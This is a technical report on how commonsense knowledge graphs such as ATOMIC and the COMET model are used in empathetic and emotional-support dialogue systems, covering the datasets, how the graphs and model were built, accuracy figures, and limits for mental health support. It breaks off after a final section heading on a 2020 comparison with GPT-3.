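# Commonsense knowledge graphs in empathetic dialogue: ATOMIC, COMET and their limits for mental health support

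## Empathetic dialogue and the knowledge that users leave unsaid

Empathetic dialogue systems are programs that converse with people and try to respond to how they feel. Since about 2020, researchers have connected some of these systems to a commonsense knowledge graph, which records what people tend to want, need and feel around an event, so that replies take account of things the user has not said. Much of this work relies on ATOMIC, a crowdsourced graph of everyday events, and on COMET, a language model that extends the graph to new events. Researchers have tried the method on ordinary conversations and on those in which a distressed person asks for support.

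Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, published a large set of conversations about emotional situations. One opens with the message "I have to make a dreadful phone call tomorrow". The message leaves out who will pick up, what the call concerns and what could go wrong. A listener can still infer that the speaker is probably anxious, probably wants the call over with, and may want help deciding what to say, because people dread calls in which they must admit a fault, ask for a favour or hear bad news. The human listener in the dataset replied "Oh no, about what?" and learned that the rent was late, that the speaker needed another week, and that the landlord was not very nice.

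Psychologists usually divide empathy into two parts. Affective empathy is an emotional response to another person's emotion, and cognitive empathy is an understanding of that person's situation and thoughts. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) draws on psychology to describe the affective part as largely automatic and the cognitive part as deliberate, relying mainly on perspective-taking, the attempt to see the situation from the other person's point of view. For example, a listener might feel uneasy on the speaker's behalf (affective) and work out that the call might be about money (cognitive). In this research, a dialogue system does not need to feel anything, and the affective part amounts to recognising an emotion and answering in a fitting tone.

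Psychologists also have a measure of success called empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's inferences match what the other person thought and felt. They compare the observer's guesses with the other person's own report. As of 2022, Lahnala and colleagues knew of no language-processing research that had done this. Researchers in the field mostly ask third parties whether a reply seems empathetic. These judgments are easier to collect but do not show whether the inference was right.

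### EmpatheticDialogues

The phone call comes from EmpatheticDialogues, which holds 24,850 conversations. Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker picked one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud", "lonely" or "furious", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Pairs of workers then held two short chats, one about each person's situation. The speaker, who had described the situation, started the chat. The listener saw only the speaker's messages, not the emotion word or the written description. Chats ran from four to eight messages and averaged 4.31. The researchers steered workers towards the emotion words chosen least often to keep those emotions in the data.

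A model tested on the dataset plays the listener. It is usually a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next and can therefore write replies. Rashkin and colleagues first trained theirs on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of the kind they wanted, the EmpatheticDialogues chats. Training raises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the model assigns to the human listener's actual reply, *y*, given the conversation so far, *x*. Human raters then score the model's own replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency.

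Under the original rules, neither the model nor the human listener sees the speaker's written description. In the phone-call conversation, that description names the late rent and the landlord before the speaker mentions either. Some later systems do use the description. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes one that runs COMET on both the description and the conversation, because the description captures the wider background to the speaker's emotion. That background is useful, but a real user would not normally provide it separately, and scores from systems that use the description are hard to compare with scores from those that don't.

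Speakers mostly leave the emotion word out. Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, checked 19,306 situation prompts in the training data and found the exact label in about 5% of them, and either the label or a word close to it in about 11%. They criticized other parts of the design more strongly. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" are separate labels, but the dataset's creators reported no test of whether a reader could tell from a situation which one the writer had picked. "Prepared" and "faithful" are arguably not emotions. A model can therefore choose the wrong label and still have understood the speaker. They also objected that raters judged selected replies without talking to the model, so the ratings do not show whether it stays empathetic over a longer exchange.

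### What emotion labels leave out

Early systems built on this dataset focused on the emotion label. Rashkin and colleagues tried the simplest version, using a classifier to guess the emotion and putting the guessed word in front of the message, so that the model read "proud I finally got promoted!" The gains were weak. For a model that writes its own replies, the average empathy rating fell from 3.25 to 3.16, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. For a larger model that selects replies from a list, the rating rose from 3.71 to 3.93. But a topic label from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts raised the same model's rating to 4.03, so the emotion label's emotional content probably does not explain the improvement.

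Later designs were more elaborate. *MoEL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate reply component for each emotion and blended their outputs according to how likely each emotion seemed. Its top guess at the speaker's emotion matched the label in 38% of cases. When a speaker had lost a job to a more experienced candidate, it replied that it was sorry and sure the speaker would "do great again". The tone is right, but the reply would fit almost any disappointment. *MIME* (Majumder, Hong and colleagues, 2020) sorted the 32 emotions by intuition into 13 positive and 19 negative ones. Its model matched the positive or negative tone of the user's emotion, but mixed some hope into its answers to bad news.

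Both systems improved modestly on earlier ones in human ratings of empathy. The objection to them is that an emotion label, even when correct, conveys too little. "Apprehensive" fits the phone call but leaves out the rent. Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes*, argued that a reply has to pick up the cause of the emotion as well as the emotion. Mirroring is also a questionable model of what good listeners do. Lahnala and colleagues cite Xie and Pu's finding that empathetic listeners often respond to sadness or anger with a question.

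*CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021) makes the most direct case for adding commonsense knowledge. In its example, a user reports a personal record on the overhead press and says it felt pretty good. A system that attends only to emotion might answer that the user must be proud, while one that also considers what had to happen first can say that the user must have worked really hard. The user stated neither the pride nor the work. Sabour and colleagues argue that people fill such gaps from general knowledge, which a dialogue system would need to get from somewhere. The argument is convincing about the gap, but it does not by itself show that a separate graph is the best way to fill it, since a listener can also ask, and a sufficiently capable language model may already make the inference.

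### Knowledge graphs and grounding

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two short phrases joined by a named relation. In the graphs used for empathetic dialogue, the phrases are an event and an inference about what probably came before, after or along with it. An entry for the phone call might join "PersonX calls the landlord" to "nervous" through the relation xReact, which stands for how the person feels. Other relations cover what the person intended, needed beforehand, wants next and undergoes as a result. Many earlier dialogue systems drew on ConceptNet, which *MISC* (2022) describes as a source of physical knowledge. ATOMIC covers social knowledge, including causes, effects and mental states, so researchers expected it to help with empathy.

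In this report, grounding means conditioning a reply on explicit inferences of this kind. The system first produces phrases such as "nervous" or "to get more time", and the reply then depends on them as well as on the user's words. The term has another common meaning in dialogue research. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the work that two speakers do to establish that they understand each other, by asking what the other meant, following up or acknowledging what they heard. A reply can be grounded in the first sense but not the second. For example, a system might infer from the graph that a dreaded call concerns money and reply warmly about money to someone who is waiting for a medical result, without asking the question that could have corrected the inference.

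### ESConv

Sympathy alone does not solve a practical problem such as unpaid rent. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second dataset, ESConv, for the larger task of reducing a person's distress and helping them cope with its cause. Each conversation is between a seeker, who asks for support, and a supporter, who gives it. Because people are not naturally good at giving this support, applicants for the supporter role had to pass a tutorial with quizzes, and 425 of 5,449 did. There were 532 seekers, about a hundred of whom also served as supporters. About three-quarters of the conversations concerned something the seeker was currently experiencing.

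Before each chat, the seeker filled in a survey with the type of problem, the main emotion, its intensity from 1 to 5, and an open description of the cause. The supporter started the chat without this information. Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies, including asking a question, reflecting the seeker's feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, making a suggestion and a catch-all category. The strategies belong to three stages, exploration, comforting and action, which Liu and colleagues adapted from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. Supporters could reorder the stages as the conversation required. Seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness during the chat and their own emotional intensity again at the end. The conversations are far longer than those in EmpatheticDialogues, averaging 29.8 messages and almost 23 minutes.

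On ESConv, a model plays the supporter. In one version Liu and colleagues tested, the model first predicts a strategy *s* from the conversation *x* and then writes a reply *y* that suits that strategy, so the probability of the whole output is *p*(*s* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*). The stated goal covers the whole conversation, which counts as effective if the seeker's emotional intensity is lower at the end.

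Average intensity in the human conversations fell from 4.04 to 2.14, but there was no comparison group, and seekers gave their second rating straight after the chat. The researchers also kept only 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected, using rules that favoured those where the seeker's intensity had dropped by at least one point, so ESConv is a set of conversations selected for success. Later work uses a somewhat larger version, which *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) puts at 1,300 dialogues. *ESC-Skills* (2026) takes 910 ESConv conversations as examples of good support and adds 196 unsuccessful ones from another source, FailedESConv.

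### Everyday empathy, emotional support and clinical care

EmpatheticDialogues tests empathy in everyday conversations, which may be about a promotion or a new puppy. A reply succeeds if it shows an understanding of what the speaker feels. Liu and colleagues treat this as one component of emotional support, which also requires the supporter to explore the problem and help the seeker deal with it. The order matters because advice to go for a walk can be offensive or even harmful if the supporter does not yet know what is wrong.

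Liu and colleagues deliberately modelled ESConv on support between friends, relatives or peers, not on counselling or clinical care, which have further requirements. They replaced the insight stage of Hill's theory, in which the helper offers new interpretations of a person's behaviour and feelings, with comforting, because reinterpretation is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also removed the skill of challenging a person's irrational beliefs. The most common problem in the dataset is nevertheless "ongoing depression", at 29.1% of conversations, although this is a category that seekers chose from a list of five and not a diagnosis.

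A professional must also establish whether the person is in danger. Shaikh and colleagues point out that clinicians need to ask clarifying questions at any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that a clinician who doesn't may send someone to hospital unnecessarily. ESConv contains few examples of such questions. In a sample of 100 conversations, about 28% of supporters' messages were follow-up questions, but only about 3% asked the seeker to clarify something already said.

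Evidence from one of these settings carries over poorly to the others. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of 18 empathy-related tasks, adapted them to another, and compared them with models trained only on the second task. How precisely the first task defined empathy, and how closely its labels followed that definition, predicted the benefit of the extra training better than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts did. The tasks define empathy differently. EPITOME, a dataset of peer-support posts about mental health, has separate scores for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025), while each EmpatheticDialogues conversation is labeled with a single emotion word.

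Clinical evidence would have to come from other studies. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 papers on dialogue systems for mental health and deliberately excluded any that evaluated clinical effectiveness. One study, by Wu and colleagues, directly tested the step from everyday empathy towards counselling. According to a 2022 review by Lahnala and colleagues, it found that training on EmpatheticDialogues and a second conversational dataset was not enough to predict empathy in motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the therapist reflects back an interpretation of what the client has said.

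## How ATOMIC records causes, needs, effects and reactions

Every inference in ATOMIC (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) answers one of nine set questions about an event, such as why the person did it or how they felt afterwards. Each question has its own relation. Six relations have names beginning with "x" and concern PersonX, the person who acts. The other three begin with "o" and concern other people, including those the event only implies, such as the person who presumably answers when someone calls for help.

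The event "PersonX gives PersonY gifts" illustrates all nine relations. The inferences below come from *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that extended the graph.

| Relation | Question | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did PersonX do it? | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What did PersonX have to do first? | buy the presents |
| xAttr | How do others see PersonX? | generous |
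| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | good about oneself |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | to hug PersonY |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX? | gets hugged |
| oReact | How do others feel? | appreciated |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | to open the gift |
| oEffect | What happens to others? | blushes |

Sap and colleagues class xIntent and xNeed as causes because they cover what came before the event. xAttr describes PersonX, and the remaining six relations are effects. Other people have no cause relations, since the person acting usually causes the event. The choice of PersonX therefore matters in a dialogue system. Suppose a user says that their landlord evicted them. If the landlord is PersonX, the graph covers the landlord's motives and has only three relations about the tenant. Rewriting the event as "PersonX gets evicted" puts the tenant in that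 role, but xIntent then makes little sense because hardly anyone intends to be evicted.

The relations also separate mental states (intents and reactions) from events (needs, wants and effects). Wants count as events because xWant records what a person would choose to do next, while xEffect records what happens to them without a choice. For example, after making someone's coffee, PersonX adds cream and sugar (xWant) and gets thanked (xEffect).

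In practice, these categories overlap. For "PersonX calls the police", one xEffect is that PersonX starts to panic, which a dialogue system could just as well treat as a feeling. In *Dense-ATOMIC*, Shen, Wu and Xia (2022) put all of ATOMIC's phrases into the same grammatical form, which made xWant and xEffect hard to tell apart, so they merged them. They also merged xReact with xAttr. That suited their purpose of predicting links between phrases, but it would cause problems in empathetic dialogue, where someone who feels irresponsible needs a different reply from someone whom others see as irresponsible.

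### Where the events came from

Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) had already collected intents and emotional reactions for about 25,000 events in *Event2Mind*. For ATOMIC, Sap and colleagues used the same definition of an event, a verb together with the words that complete it, such as "drinks dark roast in the morning". They took common phrases from stories, books, Google Ngrams (a database of word sequences and how often they occur) and the idioms listed in Wiktionary. A phrase had to occur at least five times in the stories or 100 times in a collection of blogs, or be among the 10,000 most frequent in Google Ngrams. If a verb and its object rarely occurred together, they replaced the object with a blank, as in "drinks ___ in the morning". This produced 24,313 base events, for which workers then wrote inferences.

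*Event2Mind* uses a set of 24,716 events very similar to ATOMIC's, of which 13,627 came from a collection of short crowdsourced stories, 7,066 from Google's data, 2,130 from blogs and 1,916 from idioms. Selecting by frequency favours ordinary situations, so those that few people write about are less likely to appear. The phrases average 4.6 words, which is enough for "PersonX calls the landlord" but not for adding that the rent is late and that the landlord was unpleasant last time.

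The researchers then replaced every mention of a person with PersonX, PersonY or PersonZ, so that one entry could apply to anybody. A phrase such as "breaks his arm" could then mean either "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" or "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm", which have very different consequences. For such events, three workers chose the readings that made sense, and the researchers kept those that at least two had picked. The replacement also removes information that a listener would use, since the same inferences apply whether PersonY is a manager, a partner or a stranger.

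Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning* reproduces the researchers' warning that ATOMIC's events may depict violent or problematic actions. The researchers removed a small number of outdated events but kept the violent ones so that models could learn what such events probably lead to. This is a reasonable choice for a system that talks to distressed people, since a graph without violent events would not help it respond to someone who had been attacked.

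### How workers wrote the inferences

Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at more than $12 an hour. They divided the relations into four tasks, one each for intents and reactions, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. For each event and relation, up to three workers each wrote up to four answers. They answered in their own words because a fixed list of categories would have taken time to learn and limited what they could express. Several answers could be right because they fitted different situations. For example, someone who drinks coffee may have needed to brew it or buy it.

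Some questions do not apply to some events, so workers first judged whether a relation was relevant before describing an intent, a need or anything about other people. In *Event2Mind*, they answered "Does PersonX willingly cause this event?" and gave a reason only if they said yes. In ATOMIC, they similarly indicated whether the event affected anyone other than PersonX. "PersonX sees PersonX's house", for example, has no implications for anybody else.

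These questions keep workers from inventing a motive for an accident. In *Event2Mind*, workers judged that PersonX willingly caused 86% of the events, although their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many events that lead people to seek support, such as a bereavement or a redundancy, are involuntary. For these, the graph can still supply reactions, wants and effects, but no intent and often no need.

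ATOMIC uses "none" when a worker considered the question and found no answer, and an empty list when no worker annotated that relation. In the entry shown on the dataset card, "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain" has intents ("to get out of trouble"), reactions for PersonX ("smug") and reactions for others ("annoyed"), but empty lists for the other six relations. A program would be wrong to treat those empty lists as evidence that the event has no effect on anyone.

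### Size and structure

The finished ATOMIC graph has 877,108 triples, or about 36 for each base event. The triples connect 309,515 distinct phrases, called nodes. About 59% of the triples give events (what people do or undergo), 24% give mental states (what they feel or intend) and 16% give attributes. Nodes average 2.7 words. Events average 3.3 words and mental states 2.1, while attributes are single words.

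ATOMIC also contains few chains of inference. Workers wrote inferences about the base events but not about one another's answers, so one inference seldom leads to another. Shen and colleagues counted 696,321 one-step links in their reformatted version of ATOMIC, but only 19,231 two-step paths and 509 three-step paths. A program can follow a link from calling the police to starting to panic, but it will usually find nothing about what the panic leads to. Distress often involves longer chains, for example when a lost job leads to missed rent and the missed rent to a quarrel at home.

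Shen and colleagues trained a model to fill in the missing links. On a sample of 100 base events and their inferences, it raised the number of three-step paths to almost 68 million. In a separate test, human judges found 80% of the predicted links reasonable. They accepted 91% of the links between phrases from the same base event, but 62% of the links between different base events. A chain needs links between different base events to get from one situation to another, so the longer paths should be used cautiously.

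### What a valid inference is

To check annotation quality, Sap and colleagues asked five crowdworkers to select the inferences they thought valid for 100 events. The workers accepted 86.2% on average. Acceptance was highest for PersonX's emotional reactions, at 95%, followed by intents and wants at about 91%. Needs reached 82% and attributes 78%. The high rate for reactions is encouraging for empathetic dialogue, which relies heavily on them, but a short, general word such as "happy" is easier to accept than a specific claim about what someone did beforehand.

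"Valid" here means likely for people in general. *Event2Mind* points out that a person might feel relieved, stressed or both after taking a test, and none of these answers is an error. Sap and colleagues therefore treat the annotations as a distribution over likely inferences, which can be written as *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*), the probability of an inference *i* given an event *e* and a relation *r*. The entries are lists of phrases without probabilities. A listener needs *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*, *c*), where *c* is everything known about the user, because an inference that is valid in the graph can be false for that user.

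Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, showed how easily an added fact can weaken an inference. They gave crowdworkers 24,000 pairs of an event and an inference from ATOMIC and asked for facts that would make the inference less likely without contradicting the event. In the notation above, such a fact *c* makes *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*, *c*) smaller than *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*). Someone who adopts a cat is probably seeking companionship, but this is less likely if they need a barn cat to deal with mice. Someone who has a pool party probably wants to spend time with friends, unless it is a family reunion. The workers produced about 21,000 such facts, and when other workers rated them, they agreed in 69% of cases that the fact weakened the inference. The facts that did so are ordinary circumstances that a user might mention in the next message or never mention.

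### What ATOMIC-2020 added

Hwang and colleagues enlarged the graph to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. They kept the nine social relations and added 34,000 triples to them. Social knowledge still makes up about 69% of the total. Seven new relations describe physical things, including what they are made of, where to find them and what people use them for. The largest, ObjectUse, has 165,590 triples and includes unusual uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. The other seven new relations connect events, for instance by recording which comes first or what steps an event involves.

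The most useful addition for emotional support is probably HinderedBy, whose 106,658 triples record what might stop someone from doing something. To collect them, the researchers turned each base event into a frustrated wish, such as "PersonX wants to adopt a cat but can't", and asked workers for at least two reasons. The reasons could be personal (an allergy), situational (no pet shop nearby) or social (a landlord who forbids pets), but had to be largely outside PersonX's control. Supporters need this knowledge when they suggest solutions, because the seeker often cannot follow the obvious suggestion.

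Workers were told not to give death as a reason in HinderedBy, because PersonX's death would prevent everything PersonX wanted to do, and PersonY's death would prevent everything involving PersonY. This was sensible for collecting varied answers, but it discouraged workers from recording one of the most common reasons a bereaved person can no longer do something they want to do. HinderedBy also does not solve the problem of the barn cat, because it lists obstacles to an event, and the barn cat is a reason to doubt an inference about an event that did take place.

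Another new relation, xReason, looks well suited to empathetic dialogue. It gives an explanation for an event that need not be anyone's intention. For example, a person may walk because the car has broken down (xReason), while their intent is to get home (xIntent). A listener needs this kind of explanation when something has gone wrong for a user through no choice of their own. However, ATOMIC-2020 has only 334 xReason entries, compared with 72,677 for xIntent, and a related relation, Causes, has 376. Larger relations for the order of events partly fill the gap, since what happened just before is often the cause, but they record only sequence.

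To compare accuracy, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 triples at random from each of several graphs and had three workers rate each triple. A triple counted as accepted if most workers rated it either "always/often" true or "sometimes/likely" true. Workers accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC-2020 and 88.5% of those from ATOMIC, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 86.2% that Sap and colleagues reported came from a different procedure, so the rise from 86.2% to 91.3% does not measure improvement. Most of the accepted social triples got the weaker rating. Hwang and colleagues intended this because they wanted everyday expectations, not certainties, and they describe most of the graph's knowledge as open to being overturned by further information. But this standard is weak for a dialogue system, because an inference can be accepted even if it holds for only a minority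 of people.

Researchers still use the graph as a benchmark: *Sentence Splitter* (2026) tests a training method on a subset of its relations.

### How ATOMIC differs from ConceptNet

ConceptNet is older and far larger. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph of over 8 million nodes and 21 million links, with 36 core relations and substantial vocabularies in 83 languages. Its nodes are words and phrases, and typical links record that a net is used for catching fish, that a wheel is part of a car, and that "leaves" is a form of "leaf". The material comes from volunteers, online games, dictionaries and other databases, with Wiktionary alone supplying 18.1 million links. ConceptNet was built to help programs with the meanings of words, and Hwang and colleagues found that 90% of the 3.4 million English triples in a later version were about word meanings or categories.

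ConceptNet includes relations for goals, prerequisites and consequences, but has few entries for them. Sap and colleagues put inferential relations like these at about 1% of its triples. *Automated Action Model Acquisition from Narrative Texts* (2023) reports that only 577 of ConceptNet's verbs have both a prerequisite and an effect. If a user dreads a phone call, ConceptNet may include what a telephone is for, but it is much less likely to include what people feel before a difficult call.

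Sap and colleagues also measured the overlap between ATOMIC and ConceptNet. They matched ATOMIC's relations to the nearest ones in ConceptNet and found 25% of ATOMIC's events there. Far fewer whole triples matched: 7% for wants, 6% for needs and effects, 5% for intents, 2% for reactions and none for attributes. The matching was approximate, since relations such as xIntent have no clean equivalent in ConceptNet, and it could easily miss the same idea in different words. Even so, the low figure for reactions supports the view that ATOMIC holds emotional knowledge that ConceptNet mostly lacks. The two graphs were about equally accurate in the ratings by Hwang and colleagues, where workers accepted 88.6% of ConceptNet's commonsense triples and almost exactly the same share of ATOMIC's.

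ATOMIC and ConceptNet complement each other, so Hwang and colleagues copied 172,000 ConceptNet triples into ATOMIC-2020, after removing synonyms, category labels and geographical facts. But they doubted that any graph built by hand could cover every situation a program might have to handle. A user's message rarely matches one of ATOMIC's 24,313 base events, so most dialogue systems use the graph through COMET.

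## How COMET generates inferences for new events

Users' messages are more specific than the short, general events stored in ATOMIC. ATOMIC might contain "PersonX calls the landlord", but a user is more likely to write that they keep putting off ringing the letting agency about the rent. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi, 2019) gives the example of Kai, who sees that a situation is getting out of control and manages to keep his temper. No graph is likely to contain an event that specific. Sabour and colleagues expected the same problem in empathetic dialogue, because many of the events people discuss in it are not everyday ones.

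If the program uses the closest entry instead, it often retrieves the wrong knowledge. For "went to the club", a search for "club" may return facts about a blunt weapon. *ComFact* (2022) compared automatic ways of linking ATOMIC-2020 to dialogues and stories, and found that methods without training examples for the task often picked irrelevant facts. In *COMET-M*, Ravi, Ng and Shwartz (2023) write that matching is hard because people describe the same event in different words and the right inference depends on the context.

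COMET generates inferences instead of searching for them. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a language model on ATOMIC's triples so that it could complete a triple given any event and any of the graph's relations. Given the sentence about Kai, it can generate "Kai wants to avoid trouble". It accepts ordinary names and full sentences, although its training events use PersonX in place of names and average only a few words.

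### Training

Bosselut and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, a language model from 2018, on 710,000 ATOMIC triples and kept another 167,000 for development and testing. Each triple becomes a single sequence containing the words of the event, a symbol for the relation, and the words of the inference. For example, given "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, the model is trained to produce "to buy clothes". The relation symbols are new to the model, so each starts as a set of random numbers and acquires a meaning only through training.

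The model predicts the inference one word at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the words that the crowdworker wrote:

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *e*, *r*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *e* is the event, *r* is the relation, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the words of the inference. *p*(*w*ₜ | …) is the probability the model gives to the word in position *t*, given the event, the relation and the earlier words of the inference. Σₜ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for positions 1 to *n*. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every word of the inference a probability of 1.

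Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5, then "buy" 0.2, then "clothes" 0.1. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that these words become more probable after this event and relation. The event's own words do not count towards the loss, because the model only has to generate inferences about events it is given.

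Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so *L* equals −log *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*), where *i* is the whole inference. COMET therefore supplies the probabilities that ATOMIC's lists of phrases lack. A phrase gets a high probability if workers tended to write it about similar events, whether or not it is often true of people who have lived through them.

None of the events in the test set appear in the training set, so the ratings below show how COMET performs on new events. Only about 10% of the inferences it generated used a phrase that was absent from the training triples, so COMET mostly reuses phrases from its training data. This is probably adequate for feelings, since "nervous" fits many situations, but it is a bigger limitation for needs, where a useful answer is often specific to the event.

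### Decoding and plausibility

The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to build phrases. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and produces one inference. Beam search keeps several partial phrases, extends each of them, and retains the most probable results. With five beams, it returns five different inferences.

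Bosselut and colleagues tested these methods on 100 events and all nine ATOMIC relations, with five crowdworkers judging each inference. The last column below averages their results for the five relations that dialogue systems use most: xIntent, xNeed, xWant, xEffect and xReact.

| Source of the inferences | Inferences per event and relation | Judged plausible, nine relations | Judged plausible, five relations |
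|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 2 | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 5 | 57.6% | 66.0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 10 | 56.5% | 67.9% |
| Human answers in ATOMIC | several | 86.2% | 88.7% |

When COMET gave a single answer, it scored within nine points of the human-written graph. Asking for more answers lowers the quality because the first is roughly the model's most probable phrase, and the others are less probable. Many questions also have only one or two good short answers, but the search has to return five different ones.

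Generating a list of inferences works worst when the only correct answer is "none". If PersonX eats pancakes, nobody else need feel anything, but "none" can appear only once in the list, so every other entry is wrong. Bosselut and colleagues partly attribute the low scores on relations about other people to this problem. With five beams, the rating for oReact fell from 69.8% to 45.4%, while that for xReact fell from 92.2% to 78.6%.

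The change in the rating task may also have lowered the scores. Workers judged each greedy inference by itself, but for beam search they saw the whole list and ticked every valid entry. People may tick fewer phrases in a list than they would accept one at a time. The five-relation averages are consistent with this, since they drop by 14 points between one candidate and two, then barely change as the list grows to ten. If lower-ranked answers were the whole explanation, the average should have kept falling.

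COMET also favours common answers. In a random sample of its output, "PersonX moves house" led to the reaction "happy", which the annotator accepted, but "happy" would be a bad assumption about someone whose landlord had just evicted them. When Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi used COMET to answer questions about feelings, they had to correct for this tendency because "happy" was a probable answer whatever the situation.

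### Twenty-five inferences for one message

Sabour and colleagues use COMET to generate 25 inferences for each message the user writes, five for each of five relations. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* still uses the same five relations. The 2019 ratings for five beams roughly indicate how many of the 25 inferences would be plausible.

| Relation | Judged plausible with five beams | Expected number out of five |
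|---|---|---|
| xReact | 78.64% | 3.93 |
| xIntent | 63.60% | 3.18 |
| xNeed | 57.60% | 2.88 |
| xWant | 68.40% | 3.42 |
| xEffect | 61.76% | 3.09 |
| Total | | 16.50 out of 25 |

On average, about 16.5 of the 25 inferences would be plausible. At the acceptance rates for ATOMIC's human-written answers, about 22 would be. The number would vary a good deal between events, because a model that represents an event wrongly will probably get many of its inferences wrong. A system that took only the greedy answer for each relation would have about 4.1 plausible inferences out of five. It would pass on fewer errors but also fewer ideas about the user's situation.

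Some of the plausible inferences repeat one another. Nguyen and Razniewski (2021), in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, trained COMET models on two graphs of general concepts and collected the ten most probable answers to each question. The top two answers about what a doctor can do were "visit patient" and "visit patients". The models also copied words from the question, so 45 of one model's 130 answers about chickens contained "chicken". These answers described things rather than events, but beam search tends to produce near-duplicates for both because phrases that share most of their words tend to have similar probabilities. For the dreaded phone call, "to get more time" and "to have more time" could take two of the five places under xWant. The number of distinct plausible ideas is therefore likely to be well below 16.5.

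COMET can also use one of its own inferences as input for the next, which produces the longer chains that ATOMIC mostly lacks. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi tested this on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations with three options per question. COMET answered 49.0% of questions correctly when it scored the options directly and 52.6% when it first generated intermediate inferences. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 84.4%. The gain is small, and errors accumulate along a chain. If each step is plausible 82% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps of a two-step chain are plausible only about 67% of the time.

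### The BART version and longer messages

Sabour and colleagues used a later version of COMET, which Hwang and colleagues made by training another language model, BART, on ATOMIC-2020. BART has 406 million parameters and had already learned to restore passages with missing words or shuffled sentences, using 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. On a sample of 5,000 test questions, human raters accepted 84.5% of the answers this version of COMET generated by choosing the most likely word at each step.

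This figure is not directly comparable with the 77.5% from 2019, because the earlier study counted individual workers' yes-or-no votes on nine social relations, while Hwang and colleagues used the same majority rating as for the graph itself and included physical relations. Their comparison of two models trained on the original ATOMIC is better evidence. Workers accepted 83.1% of the answers from BART and 64.1% of those from GPT2-XL, a much larger successor to the model that Bosselut and colleagues had used. The BART version is therefore very probably more accurate than the 2019 one, and 16.5 out of 25 is probably too low for it. An acceptance rate of 84.5% would give about 21 out of 25, but that is probably too high because it assumes that the fifth answer is as good as the first.

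All these ratings are for short, clean events that resemble the training data. A user's message often describes several events at once, and COMET tends to mix them up. Ravi and colleagues cite a headline about Stevie Wonder announcing at a London concert that he will have kidney surgery. COMET inferred that he has to cancel the concert, as if the surgery and the announcement happened at the same time.

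In a test of the BART version on 100 events taken from sentences in news reports, dialogues, stories and blogs, workers judged 26% of its inferences never likely and 37% irrelevant to the sentence. Most of the sentences contained more than one event, and in 30% of cases the inference was entirely about a different event from the one in question. The test covered causes, effects, obstacles and the order of events, so the error rate for feelings could be different. But the test sentences are closer than ATOMIC's events to what a distressed person would write, and a reply based on the wrong event could seem inattentive. Negated events, such as not getting a job, cause further errors.

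Ravi and colleagues improved COMET considerably by training it further on more suitable data. They collected about 35,000 human-written inferences, each about one marked event in a complex sentence, and used 60% of them for training. The share of COMET's inferences judged never likely fell to 7%, and the share judged irrelevant fell to 19%. Much of the problem therefore came from the simple events COMET was first trained on. The improved model still needs another program to find the events in a sentence and mark the one to ask about.

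### The 2020 comparison with GPT-3

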